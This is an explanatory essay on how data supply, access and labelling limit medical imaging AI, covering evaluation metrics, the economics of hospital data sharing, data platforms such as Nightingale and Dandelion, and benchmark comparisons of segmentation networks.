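# Supply-side data science in medical imaging and its implications for equitable global health AI

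## How imaging AI uses data, and what the supply-side view claims

Medical imaging AI is software that uses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound pictures or photographs of the eye and skin to estimate whether a patient has a disease. Most of it uses machine learning. Programmers give a program many past scans, and it adjusts itself until its outputs match the known answers, so they don't have to write down what a tumour looks like. Hospitals make those scans during ordinary care. Whether anyone can train on them depends on whether the hospital kept them and will let researchers use them, and whether somebody recorded the patient's diagnosis.

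The supply-side view holds that this production and release of usable data, more than algorithms, limits what imaging AI can do and whom it serves. "Supply-side data science" is a descriptive label, not an established school; the literature refers to a data bottleneck, health data poverty and data sovereignty. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* (Kohli, Summers and Geis, 2017) reports that the common theme among attendees at a 2016 conference on machine intelligence in medical imaging was that everyone in the field was "data starved". *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* (2020) still listed the lack of large, curated, representative and expertly labelled training data among the chief obstacles.

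### From one chest X-ray to a trained model

Suppose a radiographer takes a chest X-ray of a woman who has coughed for three weeks. A radiologist looks at the image and types a short report saying that a shadow in the right lung may be tuberculosis. The hospital's archive stores both. The image has now served its purpose in her care, but people have to do much more work on it before it can help train a model.

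Developers start by removing patients' identities. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) describes this step for 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from the Mayo Clinic in the United States (a study is one examination, which may include several images). The team placed white boxes over text, faces and anything else that could identify a patient. It then ran a program that discarded about 6% of the images as outliers, such as blank pictures and X-rays of other body parts.

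The image also needs a label, which is the answer attached to it. A laboratory test of the woman's sputum would provide a good label. The radiologist's report is easier to get, but somebody has to turn its prose into a yes or a no. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. For PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 110,000 studies, radiologists reviewed 27% of the reports by hand, and software labelled the rest. For CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital, a rule-based program extracted findings from the reports, classified them as positive, negative or uncertain, and left blank any that a report did not mention. Labelling from reports introduces errors. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, describe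 a follow-up scan whose report does not repeat a finding that everyone already knows about, which can lead the software to label a sick patient as healthy.

The developers now divide the images into three sets. The largest is the training set. A smaller validation set helps them choose between versions of the model, and they hold back the test set until the end. The Mayo team split its data 80%, 10% and 10%, keeping all of each patient's images in the same set. Otherwise, the woman's January X-ray could be in the training set and her March X-ray in the test set, and the model could score well by recognising her instead of the disease.

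During training, the model turns an image into a score between 0 and 1. A procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next score will be a little closer. After many rounds, the developers run the model on the test set and publish the result. If all goes well, a hospital then uses the model on a new patient, whose image has no label yet.

That new patient may live far from the first one. A test set drawn at random from the original pool measures how well the model does on more patients of the same kind, imaged on the same machines. It shows little about how the model would do at a rural clinic with an older X-ray unit and more tuberculosis. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore insist test data must match the population on which doctors will use the model, and they note that it commonly does not. A representative dataset is one whose patients,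 diseases and equipment match those of the place where the model will be used. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Some shifts are easy to miss. X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) sometimes show a chest drain, which is the treatment for it. A model can come to rely on the drain. It will then do well on the test set but badly on the patients it was meant to help, who have just come in and don't yet have a drain.

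### Measuring how well a model does

An invented example shows what the usual measures capture. Ten people have chest X-rays at a clinic. Four have tuberculosis, and a model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It scores the six without tuberculosis 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The clinic sends everyone who scores above 0.55 for a sputum test.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. Every model involves a trade-off between the two. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four cases, but it would also flag three healthy people, and specificity would drop to 50%.

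AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. For example, four diseased and six healthy people form 24 diseased-healthy pairs. If the model ranks 20 of them correctly, its AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

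AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of flagged people who have the disease. A simple way to approximate it is to lower the threshold to each diseased person's score in turn and average the precision at each step. For these ten people, the four precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83.

A screening van could use the same model where disease is rarer. In this example, the four patients would stay the same, but ten healthy people would replace each healthy person at the clinic, each with that person's score.

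| | Clinic (4 of 10 diseased) | Screening van (4 of 64 diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% |
| Precision | 75% | 23% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The model has not changed, yet more than three quarters of its alarms are now false. AUPRC, unlike AUROC, reflects this burden of false alarms, which is why many researchers recommend it for rare diseases. But because AUPRC depends on how common the disease is, nobody can compare figures from two countries without knowing the prevalence in each test set.

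Choosing models by AUPRC can also be unfair to groups with less disease. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting any misranked pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the pair is near the top of the ranking, where people from groups with more disease tend to be. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% disease and one with 1%, choosing improvements by AUPRC favoured the first group, and in the more realistic version it made the model worse for the second. Choosing by AUROC improved the model for both. Tests on four real datasets, all of them tables rather than images, gave mixed results where the two groups had similar rates of disease and showed a clearer bias where the rates were far apart.

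AUROC also has a limitation, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then look safe. They advise against AUPRC but recommend reporting AUROC with a check that predicted risks match observed ones and a measure of clinical benefit. In their view, no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on the decision threshold, which is a medical choice. For one ovarian tumour model, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. Clinicians from different countries have given acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

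### Three kinds of scarcity

When researchers say they lack data, they may mean that nobody took the images, that the images exist but they cannot access them, or that they have the images but no usable labels or descriptions. *Beyond high hopes* (Nittas, Daniore and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 112 narrative reviews and opinion pieces on machine learning in imaging and found that the literature lists image scarcity, image silos and annotation scarcity as separate problems. Its sample is expert opinion and is geographically skewed, since every first author worked in Europe, North America, Asia or Australia. Separating the three problems matters because money spent on one may do nothing for the others.

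When medical images are missing because nobody took them, the gap is a health care problem first and a data science problem second. *Strengthening medical imaging capacity*, a 2025 resolution of the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, calls access to imaging equipment "highly inequitable globally". It urges governments to invest in machines, maintenance and staff, and to work out running costs before they buy or accept a scanner. A 2026 resolution on teleradiology, in which specialists elsewhere interpret the images, builds on the first, according to ISR's *From Global Commitments to Local Impact*. Data-sharing agreements cannot replace these measures. Rich countries also have few images of some diseases, because the diseases are so rare that even a large hospital sees few cases.

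Researchers in richer countries routinely struggle to get access to images that already exist. In *The data we already have*, Olivia Prior describes this problem at a Spanish research institute. A project there on diagnosing brain tumours from ordinary MRI had good results and television coverage, but it stopped because the group could not get enough data to take the method towards clinical use. Another project was meant to cover all cancers but was narrowed to colorectal cancer, because only that department had a signed approval. Prior concludes that hospitals hold plenty of images but have few ways to share them. This is one researcher's experience, but the sizes of datasets also suggest it. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025) introduced what was then the largest public chest X-ray collection from multiple sites, with 160,000 studies. The Mayo Clinic's internal set is about nineteen times as large.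 The remedies for this problem are legal and organisational, such as approvals, consent and agreements between institutions, but some are technical. *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets* (2021), by Magudia, Bridge and colleagues, describes how hard it was for staff at a Boston teaching hospital just to retrieve old examinations from the archive.

Researchers can access some images but still not use them. Galbusera and Cina (2024), in *Image annotation and curation in radiology*, note that hospitals have large quantities of images that cannot be used to train a supervised model (one that learns from labels) because they are unlabelled. Labels are often missing because routine care does not require detailed annotation. Poor documentation can also limit an image's use. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* found public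 eye datasets with incomplete records of where the images came from and whom they showed, so developers cannot judge whether the data suit a given population. Skilled people's time, links to laboratory results and careful documentation help make images usable.

The mix differs with national income. For the year to June 2027, the World Bank classes countries as low- and middle-income (LMICs) if their gross national income is $14,375 per person or less, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The category is broad and depends on income statistics rather than on a country's hospitals. Togo, for example, moved from low to lower-middle income in 2026 mainly because a census had reduced its population estimate by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

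In high-income countries the scans mostly exist, and the main problems are access and labelling. Many LMICs have these problems too, but their first problem is that scans are missing. *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms* notes that lower-income countries have less capacity both to generate data and to refine them. The evidence for this contrast is more descriptive than quantitative, and the situation surely varies within countries. A teaching hospital in a middle-income capital may have a full archive and no one to label it, while a district hospital in the same country has no working scanner.

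For patients, the outcome can be the same whichever shortage caused it. *Health data poverty* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) gave this outcome its name and defines it as the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because adequately representative data are scarce. The paper warns that the resulting tools might also cause harm. By this definition, a country with full archives can still be data-poor if nobody can use the data in them.

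### A strong and a moderate form

The claim that data is the bottleneck takes several forms. The strong form of this supply-side view holds that algorithms hardly matter. Any competent modern method would produce about the same results from the same data, so only better data can improve them. Prior comes close to this in writing that "The architectures are smart enough." The moderate form holds that an extra month or dollar currently yields more when spent on data than on new algorithms. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Health Data Platforms*, give the economic version, that the bottleneck is the scarcity of usable clinical data.

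One solid case of a new method getting much better results from old data would disprove the strong form. The moderate form could still hold after many such cases, because it compares the rates of return on new data and new methods. Testing it requires figures for the costs and gains of both. Studies of how performance grows with training set size provide part of this evidence. The answer could also differ by disease and country.

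Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical-imaging competitions on the platform Kaggle, each of which scored entries on two separate test sets. In five of them, the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the noise in the scoring, so the choice among good algorithms often made no measurable difference. This is some early evidence for the supply-side view, but all the entrants used the methods of their day, and the result doesn't rule out a new method that outperforms them all.

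They also found that, across 478 studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, sample sizes grew over the years but accuracy did not improve with them. Larger studies tended to report worse results, probably partly because small studies overstate how well their models work, while large, varied cohorts are closer to real life. Among the large studies, however, later ones did better than earlier ones, which suggests that better methods helped. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the supply-side view.

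A defender of the moderate form can reply that the claim was always about usable data rather than the number of scans. This reply is fair only if "usable" is defined in advance, for example as accessible, properly labelled and representative of the patients in question. If it means whatever data turn out to improve the model, no experiment could count against the view.

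## The economic case that usable data is the scarce input

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, an economist and a physician, arrive at the moderate form of the supply-side view through their own model, which predicts which emergency patients doctors should test for a heart attack. They argue that the model would be very valuable to hospitals. They then reject the usual explanations for why hospitals have so few tools like it and conclude that the main obstacle is data.

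### A model that finds wasted and missing tests

These heart attacks are new blockages in the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors cannot diagnose a blockage from symptoms, since chest pain may also come from a pinched nerve or acid reflux. Blood tests and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, give only hints. To confirm a blockage, doctors need cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure that they order either directly or after a cheaper stress test. Both tests are expensive, so doctors reserve them for patients who seem likely enough to have a blockage. The decision to test is therefore partly a prediction, which a machine can also attempt.

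Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model on the electronic records of a large academic hospital, using thousands of variables to predict whether a test would find a blockage. They then calculated the cost per year of life gained at each level of predicted risk. They repeated the analysis on a 20% national sample of emergency visits by people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Those records are less detailed but represent the whole country.

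The tests that doctors had ordered cost an average of $89,714 per life-year, below the limit of $100,000 or $150,000 that American analysts commonly use. But the cost varied widely with patients' predicted risk. It was $1,352,466 per life-year in the group that the model put at lowest risk, $318,603 in the next group, and $46,017 in the riskiest fifth. With a cut-off of $150,000 per life-year, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests.

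Doctors also failed to test many patients who probably needed a test. Only 38.3% of the riskiest tenth of patients had one. That figure does not prove a mistake, because untested patients have no results to check the model against, and doctors may have noticed something missing from the records. The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious cardiac event within 30 days, a rate at which clinical guidelines would have called for a test.

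They also used the fact that more patients are tested during some emergency shifts than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had a death rate 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower. Across all patients, extra testing made no detectable difference. This comparison works only if the shifts were otherwise alike, but it is much more convincing than the model's accuracy alone.

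### Rejecting the other explanations

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that hospitals would have a financial reason to want the model under either of two payment systems. A hospital that bills for each procedure would use it to find high-risk patients, who tend to need profitable procedures and intensive care, while one that receives a fixed sum per patient would use it to identify tests to drop. They also point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved hundreds of AI and software medical devices over the previous decade. While preparing for a randomised trial in a large hospital system, they report, they found that doctors are eager to use tools that improve their performance, provided that data first convince them the tools will help.

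None of these rebuttals is conclusive. The hospital that bills for each procedure would want to use the model only to add tests, and it would lose income by dropping the 62%. The FDA's approvals show that regulation doesn't stop every product, but they also show that a shortage of data doesn't, since developers found the data to build hundreds of them. Doctors who help to plan a trial of a new tool are probably keener on it than most doctors.

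The positive evidence that usable data is scarce comes from Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own experience obtaining it. They had to find out where the hospital kept its records, then extract and clean them. The hospital had stored the ECG tracings only as PDF images, so they wrote software to convert the images back into numbers. They could do this only because one of them worked for the hospital. The other was on the faculty of the same university but had no access. Any analyst they wanted to hire had to join the hospital's staff, and the grant money had to go through the hospital too. The work took more than eight years. They call the access restrictions a major reason for this, although they admit in a footnote that an honest account would put more of the blame on themselves.

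This is good evidence that poor access to data made the model slow to build. It is weaker evidence about why clinics lack such tools, because after those eight years the two had their data and a working model but were still preparing to try it on patients. The project also isn't medical imaging in the usual sense, since the model learned mostly from ordinary health records, with ECG tracings added. Scans raise similar problems of storage and access, but the eight years don't measure the delay in radiology.

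### Why hospitals hold back data that others could use

A market may not solve the problem, even if hospital data are valuable enough that buyers should be willing to pay for them and hospitals should be willing to sell. A hypothetical example shows why.

Suppose five hospitals in a city each have 20,000 chest X-rays that they could release to the others. To prepare its images, a hospital would spend $200,000 on removing patients' identities, linking each image to the patient's later diagnosis and paying lawyers. A 1% risk of a $5 million privacy breach brings the expected cost to $250,000. The other four hospitals would each gain $90,000, or $360,000 in total, from the better models they could train with the images. The hospital that releases the images would gain nothing, because it can already use them.

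One release therefore costs $250,000 and brings the other hospitals $360,000. The table shows how one hospital fares depending on what it and the other four do.

| | The other four release | The other four hold back |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital releases | +$110,000 | −$250,000 |
| This hospital holds back | +$360,000 | $0 |

Each of the five hospitals is $250,000 better off withholding its data, whatever the others do. All five therefore release nothing, although each would gain $110,000 if they all released their data.

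If 100 rural clinics could also use the images and each gained $5,000, the benefit of one release would rise by $500,000. Its cost would hardly change, because training a model on an X-ray does not use the X-ray up. Economists call such goods nonrival, unlike a scanner, which two hospitals cannot both have on the same morning.

The hospital could charge $70,000 for each copy of its images. The four other hospitals would pay a total of $280,000, which covers the cost. But no clinic would pay $70,000 for images worth $5,000 to it, so the clinics would go without, even though supplying them would cost almost nothing. Charging the clinics less would help if the hospital could stop the other hospitals from getting the images at the lower price and was willing to write a hundred small contracts.

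Mullainathan and Obermeyer call open data "a classic public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it but no single party has much reason to provide it. They think these incentives matter more than privacy, because hospitals can already remove patients' identities and keep data in secure computing environments. An archive is a public good only once its owner opens it, because until then the owner can keep people out. The owner also bears most of the cost of opening it.

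Hospitals can also raise this cost unnecessarily. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that many had signed contracts with image-storage companies that charge a high fee for each image retrieved. Others delete or overwrite data because they believe they are short of space.

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) adds that a firm may withhold data because it fears that competitors will use the data to replace it. An earlier version of the paper (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) illustrates the loss from withholding data with software for diagnosing skin cancer. If each hospital trains the software on only its own patients' images, every version learns from a small sample. If competing developers could all use the images of every patient in the country, or the world, doctors everywhere would have better software. But a single hospital may not earn enough from selling its images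 widely to make it do so.

In their model, each firm's output, Y, generates data as a by-product. The amount of data that a firm can use is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y

where x is the share of its own data that the firm uses, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it can get, N is the number of firms and α is the weight of its own data. If firms share nothing, x̃ is zero and N drops out of the formula. A hospital in a country with 500 hospitals then learns no more than one in a country with five. If hospitals share any fixed fraction of their data, each of them learns more as the number of hospitals grows.

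In Jones and Tonetti's full model, with illustrative numbers, firms that own the data sell 13% of it to others, whereas a planner who also cared about privacy would share 56%. When people own the data about themselves, they sell 49%. Welfare, measured in consumption, is about 7% below the best possible level when firms own the data, and about 60% below when selling data is banned. These results depend on parameter values that Jones and Tonetti chose, some by what they call a casual guess, and they warn against comparing the numbers with the actual US economy.

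The model also assumes that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the model may therefore describe a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy. Even within radiology, the assumption looks doubtful when hospitals differ in their patients and machines. A hospital whose patients are unlike those at other hospitals then gains less from data sharing than the model predicts.

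Jones and Tonetti's conclusions also depend on how they define data and rivalry, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* points out. This objection partly applies to medical imaging. Copying a finished dataset uses up nothing, but labelling images takes radiologists' time away from patients, and a research group that shares its images early may lose its head start. Nonrivalry is a property of data that somebody has already made usable. It explains why sharing such data widely is efficient, but not who should pay to make it usable in the first place.

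### Nightingale and Dandelion

In the invented city, a donor could pay the $250,000 for each release, or a company could gather the images and charge for access. Mullainathan and Obermeyer have tried both approaches.

Nightingale Open Science is their non-profit platform. Donors pay for it to build datasets with hospitals in several countries, and researchers use them on a secure cloud service. Chicago Booth, the business school that hosts the platform, says on its *Nightingale Open Science* page that users may not download the data or use them commercially. Each image has a label that records what happened to the patient instead of what a doctor thought of the image. Learning from outcomes might let a model detect things that doctors miss, because a model that learns from doctors' opinions will at best reproduce them, including their errors.

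By April 2024 the platform held more than 160 terabytes of data, and researchers and students from over 50 countries had used it, according to Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science Expands Data Access* (2024). Universities can now also host the data on their own computers. A joint programme of the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses was one of the first to join this arrangement, and it gives its members free access to the data, according to UCSF's *Nightingale Open Science*.

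Neuroanalytics' *Nightingale* lists eight datasets. The largest contains 175,000 biopsy slides from breast cancer patients, and another has 75,000 microscope images for detecting tuberculosis. The two X-ray datasets together have 71,500 chest X-rays, fewer than half the number of studies in ReXGradient-160K, so Nightingale's advantage in radiology is its outcome labels, not its size. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer described the platform, they expected it to expand soon to Cameroon and to Tamil Nadu in southern India. The list includes a dataset of 4,500 people from Tamil Nadu but none identified as coming from Cameroon.

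Mullainathan and Obermeyer co-founded the company Dandelion Health and hold equity in it, as they disclose in the first footnote of "Health Data Platforms". They therefore stand to gain if readers accept that health data platforms are what medicine lacks. Their argument could still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence from people without a financial stake.

They argue that earlier private efforts had failed to open up data for AI developers. Groups of hospitals had pooled their records, but mainly to sell analyses to drug companies, and they usually left out images and waveforms such as ECGs. Academic hospitals negotiated slowly and treated unusual patients. Technology companies wanted the data for themselves. Under Dandelion's plan, hospitals would still own their data, but Dandelion would remove patients' identities, store the data in a secure cloud environment and lease access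 to anyone building a product that would improve care.

At the time, the company had agreements with up to five large US health systems. By May 2026, its network covered 73 hospitals and more than 15 million patients, according to *Dandelion Health* (Chowdhry, 2026). Montefiore Einstein, a hospital system in New York, is a recent member (Montefiore Einstein, 2025). The data include ECG waveforms, videos of the beating heart and radiology images (HLTH, *Dandelion Health Secures $14M Series A Led by Healthier Capital*, 2026).

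In the announcement of that $14 million investment, Dandelion Health (2026) describes itself as a platform "for life sciences" and promises growth in drug development, the market its founders had criticized earlier consortia for serving. Unlike those consortia, it offers images and waveforms, and it still counts AI developers among its intended customers. But a company that leases data has to serve buyers who can pay, and in health care these are often drug companies. A market can therefore make data available and still leave out those who would gain most from cheap access, such as the rural clinics in the invented example.

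### Shared tasks, rewards and unlabelled images

*Comment on “Health Data Platforms”* (Papyan, Donoho and Donoho, 2024), a reply in the same volume by two data scientists and a neurosurgeon, supports the idea of a platform but argues that a field needs more than data to advance. It credits much of the progress in machine learning to what it calls the common task framework, in which an organiser publishes a dataset, sets a task and fixes a measure of success. Researchers compete for a reward, and a leaderboard shows who is ahead. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored such contests from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, and face, fingerprint and speech recognition all developed through them. After five to ten years of annual contests, the entries typically matched or exceeded human performance, whichever modelling technique was in fashion.

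This history partly supports the supply-side view. Papyan and colleagues argue that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had more influence by co-creating MNIST, a public dataset of handwritten digits, than through any model he built for it. Researchers still use MNIST, while newer models have replaced LeCun's early ones. But the history also shows that data was not enough on its own, since every contest also had a clear task, a common measure and a prize. Contests do not always work well in medicine either, because how much a shared task reveals depends on its test set. The Kaggle competitions that Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined had leaderboards, but noise in the scoring was often larger than the differences between the best entries.

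Papyan and colleagues think Nightingale lacked the reward. DARPA gave winners generous research grants, and Netflix paid $1 million to the team that won its contest to improve film recommendations. Papyan and colleagues suggest that Nightingale should also reward people who contribute data or design a challenge. A prize for the best algorithm would not give a hospital a reason to open its archive, but in the example of the five hospitals, a payment of a little over $250,000 per release would be enough to change each hospital's decision.

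Papyan and colleagues also question Nightingale's reliance on labels. All of its datasets had labels at the time, but labelling is expensive, and hospitals hold far more unlabelled images than labelled ones. In self-supervised learning, a model first learns the general structure of images, for example by working out which altered pictures come from the same original, and needs labels only afterwards to learn a particular task. They cite evidence that this works for medical images and advise Nightingale to take in large collections with few or rough labels. If they are right, self-supervised learning has made more data usable than Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed. That counts against the strong form of the supply-side view, because the value of an archive then depends partly on the algorithms available to learn from it.

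Computing is also scarce for some researchers. Nightingale charged $1 an hour for a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train neural networks, and Papyan and colleagues thought that universities' own clusters would be much cheaper for academics. Nightingale now hosts its data at universities, which addresses part of this criticism.

Their broadest disagreement concerns what happens before and after a platform like Nightingale does its work. They say the two largest challenges are getting data out of the places where they are locked up, such as a hospital's record system or a surgeon's video microscope, and putting finished models into use. The first is consistent with Mullainathan and Obermeyer's diagnosis, but the second is close to the barriers that pair had set aside.

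### Evaluation and payment join the list

Three years after the conference, Obermeyer gave a congressional committee a longer list of obstacles, with data still first (Obermeyer, 2025, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*). His example was sudden cardiac death, which kills more than 300,000 Americans a year. An implanted defibrillator can prevent it, but doctors struggle to choose the right patients, and two-thirds of implanted devices never fire. Obermeyer and colleagues built a model that estimates the risk from an ECG. Assembling the data took ten years, and they eventually did the work in Sweden, where it was quicker and easier than in the United States despite European data rules.

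The published result gives some support to the idea that new data can matter more than new algorithms. The network was standard, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that there was "nothing interesting about it" and that the interesting part was the data. The group had matched more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs from about 180,000 patients to national death certificates. The model identified about 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and they died suddenly at a rate of 7% a year, compared with 4.6% among those flagged by the standard ultrasound test. The signal also held up on separate data from the United States and Taiwan.

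Nobody has yet shown that using the model saves lives, and it needs randomised trials before doctors can rely on it (Patient Care Online, 2026). A direct test of the supply-side view would have to compare several algorithms on the Swedish data. Still, it is hard to see how a better network could have learned to predict sudden death from ECGs that nobody had linked to deaths.

The testimony differs from "Health Data Platforms" on regulation and payment. The earlier work argues that FDA regulation "cannot be a binding constraint", but Obermeyer tells Congress that FDA approval costs nearly $1 million in consultants and experts and takes months or even years. He says this keeps many models from reaching patients and favours firms that are good at dealing with government. He wants the agency to judge a model mainly by how well it predicts on new data that represent the whole population.

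According to the earlier work, hospitals have reason to adopt a good model however they are paid. The testimony attributes low private investment largely to "paralyzing uncertainty over the prices that insurers will pay" and recommends that the agency that runs Medicare pay for models that improve care or reduce its cost.

Some of these statements can be reconciled. A hospital may be glad to use a model that somebody gives it, while an investor won't pay to develop one without knowing who will buy it. Obermeyer also still holds that clinics lack AI because developers produce too few good tools, not because doctors are slow to adopt them. But the statements about the FDA are much harder to reconcile. Most likely, there are several obstacles at once, and removing one makes the next more visible. This is consistent with the moderate supply-side view, which claims only that the next dollar does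 more when spent on data than on algorithms. That view doesn't imply that spending on data does more than spending on evaluation or on buying tools that work.

Data are also needed to evaluate AI tools. Obermeyer cites reviews which found that many FDA-authorised devices rely on fairly small datasets from a single site. This helps to answer the objection that hundreds of companies found enough data to build a product, because they may have had enough to win approval but not enough to show that the product works elsewhere. Dandelion, which Obermeyer co-founded according to the testimony, is now working with the American Heart Association to test AI tools for heart disease on its own data. The company could therefore profit if regulators adopted his proposal.

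### Locked-up data and data that nobody created

All of these arguments start from wealthy health systems. American hospitals make scans and ECGs because patients need them and insurers pay for them, so researchers only have to cover the cost of obtaining the data and making them usable. Sweden went further by keeping national death records that researchers could match to ECGs. In such places, it makes sense to see the problem as one of access and to look for solutions in platforms, contracts and legal guidance.

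Suppose, however, that the invented city has a sixth hospital, without a working X-ray machine. Neither a donor who pays for lawyers and de-identification nor a company that leases access would get any images from it. Somebody would first have to buy a machine, staff it and keep it running, in addition to paying the $250,000 for release. The public-good argument applies even more strongly here, because the first copy costs more and outsiders still share in the benefit, but the remedy has to include funding the imaging itself. Many hospitals in LMICs resemble the sixth hospital more than the other five, at least for some kinds of scan, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's case includes no evidence on what it would take to supply them.

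*AI-Enhanced Handheld ECGs to Screen for Prior Myocardial Infarction in Rural India* describes research in Tamil Nadu on a model that uses a $60 handheld ECG device to find people who have had a heart attack without knowing it, so that doctors can prescribe cheap drugs to prevent another. The researchers had no existing archive to draw on, so no change in American-style access rules would have given them the recordings they needed. They had to assemble a new dataset that linked the device's signals to hospital-grade heart ultrasound results, and they collected the data at government-run health camps, according to MIT Better World's *Economics and AI Join Forces to Expand Reach of Diagnostics*.

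Even so, the team first trained the model on Swedish data and then refined it on the Indian data. Because data is nonrival, using the Swedish ECGs to help patients in Tamil Nadu did not reduce their value in Sweden. Mullainathan and Obermeyer would expect images to transfer well too. They write that standard imaging methods make a chest X-ray from India look much like one from San Francisco, and that differences between machines are small compared with differences in how doctors record diagnoses. The Tamil Nadu study, however, notes that most medical AI comes from high-income settings and performs worse in other populations. The worse images and models transfer, the less poor countries gain when rich ones open their archives, and the more of the money has to go into creating new data locally.

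The work in Tamil Nadu also shows that a finished dataset is an early step, even leaving aside the obstacles to using AI in poorly equipped clinics. In *Scalable AI for Diagnosis of Silent Heart Attacks in Tamil Nadu, India*, J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes plans to collect more data and then run a randomised evaluation of a tool that refers high-risk people for further care.

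## What more data buys, compared with better algorithms

Researchers can compare the effects of data and algorithms by holding one fixed and changing the other. If the strong form of the supply-side view is right, all competent methods should do about equally well on the same scans, and adding scans should help more than changing the method.

### Newer networks on the same scans

Most careful tests of algorithms concern segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 100 and no overlap scores 0.

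The standard design for this task is U-Net, a convolutional neural network from 2015 that analyses an image mainly through small neighbourhoods of pixels. In 2018, a group in Heidelberg released nnU-Net, software that automatically sets up a U-Net for a new dataset, including how much of a scan the network processes at once. Other researchers have since published many designs and reported that they do better. Several are transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly.

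In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) checked these claims. They trained 19 old and new set-ups on six public datasets of 3D scans, with the same limit on graphics memory for each. All but one started from scratch, without extra data. The team split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They also examined whether each dataset could be used to tell good methods from bad ones. On a popular set of 30 abdominal scans, a single method's score varied more between parts than scores varied between methods. Researchers who claimed a better network had used a median of three datasets.

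The table gives Dice scores on the three datasets that separated the methods best.

| Network | Type | Kidneys and tumours | Abdominal organs | Heart | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, largest version | Convolutional | 88.7 | 89.7 | 91.5 | 66 |
| MedNeXt | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | 88.3 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 68 |
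| CoTr | Transformer with convolutional parts | 84.6 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR-V2 | Transformer | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 8 |

The original nnU-Net beat all four transformers on the kidney and abdominal scans, although two of them did slightly better on the heart scans. MedNeXt came first on five of the six datasets, so a newer design can help. But MedNeXt took more than seven times as long to train as the original nnU-Net, and enlarging nnU-Net brought similar gains on the kidney and abdominal scans. When Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba component of U-Mamba, another new network, it did about as well as before.

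Software settings mattered far more than the choice of network. A transformer called SwinUNETR scored 81.3 on the kidney scans inside nnU-Net but 52.8 on the same scans inside a rival package, Auto3DSeg, with its default settings, even though only the second version had been pretrained on other data. That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms hardly matter. The idea could still hold if it is limited to well-configured networks, but then people who can configure networks well are another scarce input.

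Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net, so they had an interest in the outcome. They limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on fairly small datasets, and expect that transformers may do better once they can be pretrained on more data.

A later test partly confirms their result. In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 variants of U-Net on 20 datasets of two-dimensional images, from ultrasound to microscope slides. On new images from the same datasets, more than 80% of the variants were not significantly better than the original U-Net. The newer designs had a clearer advantage on eight other datasets, where they were tested without further training. Over the decade, the performance of each year's best network rose by only 1–2% on familiar datasets, but by more than 3% on unfamiliar ones.

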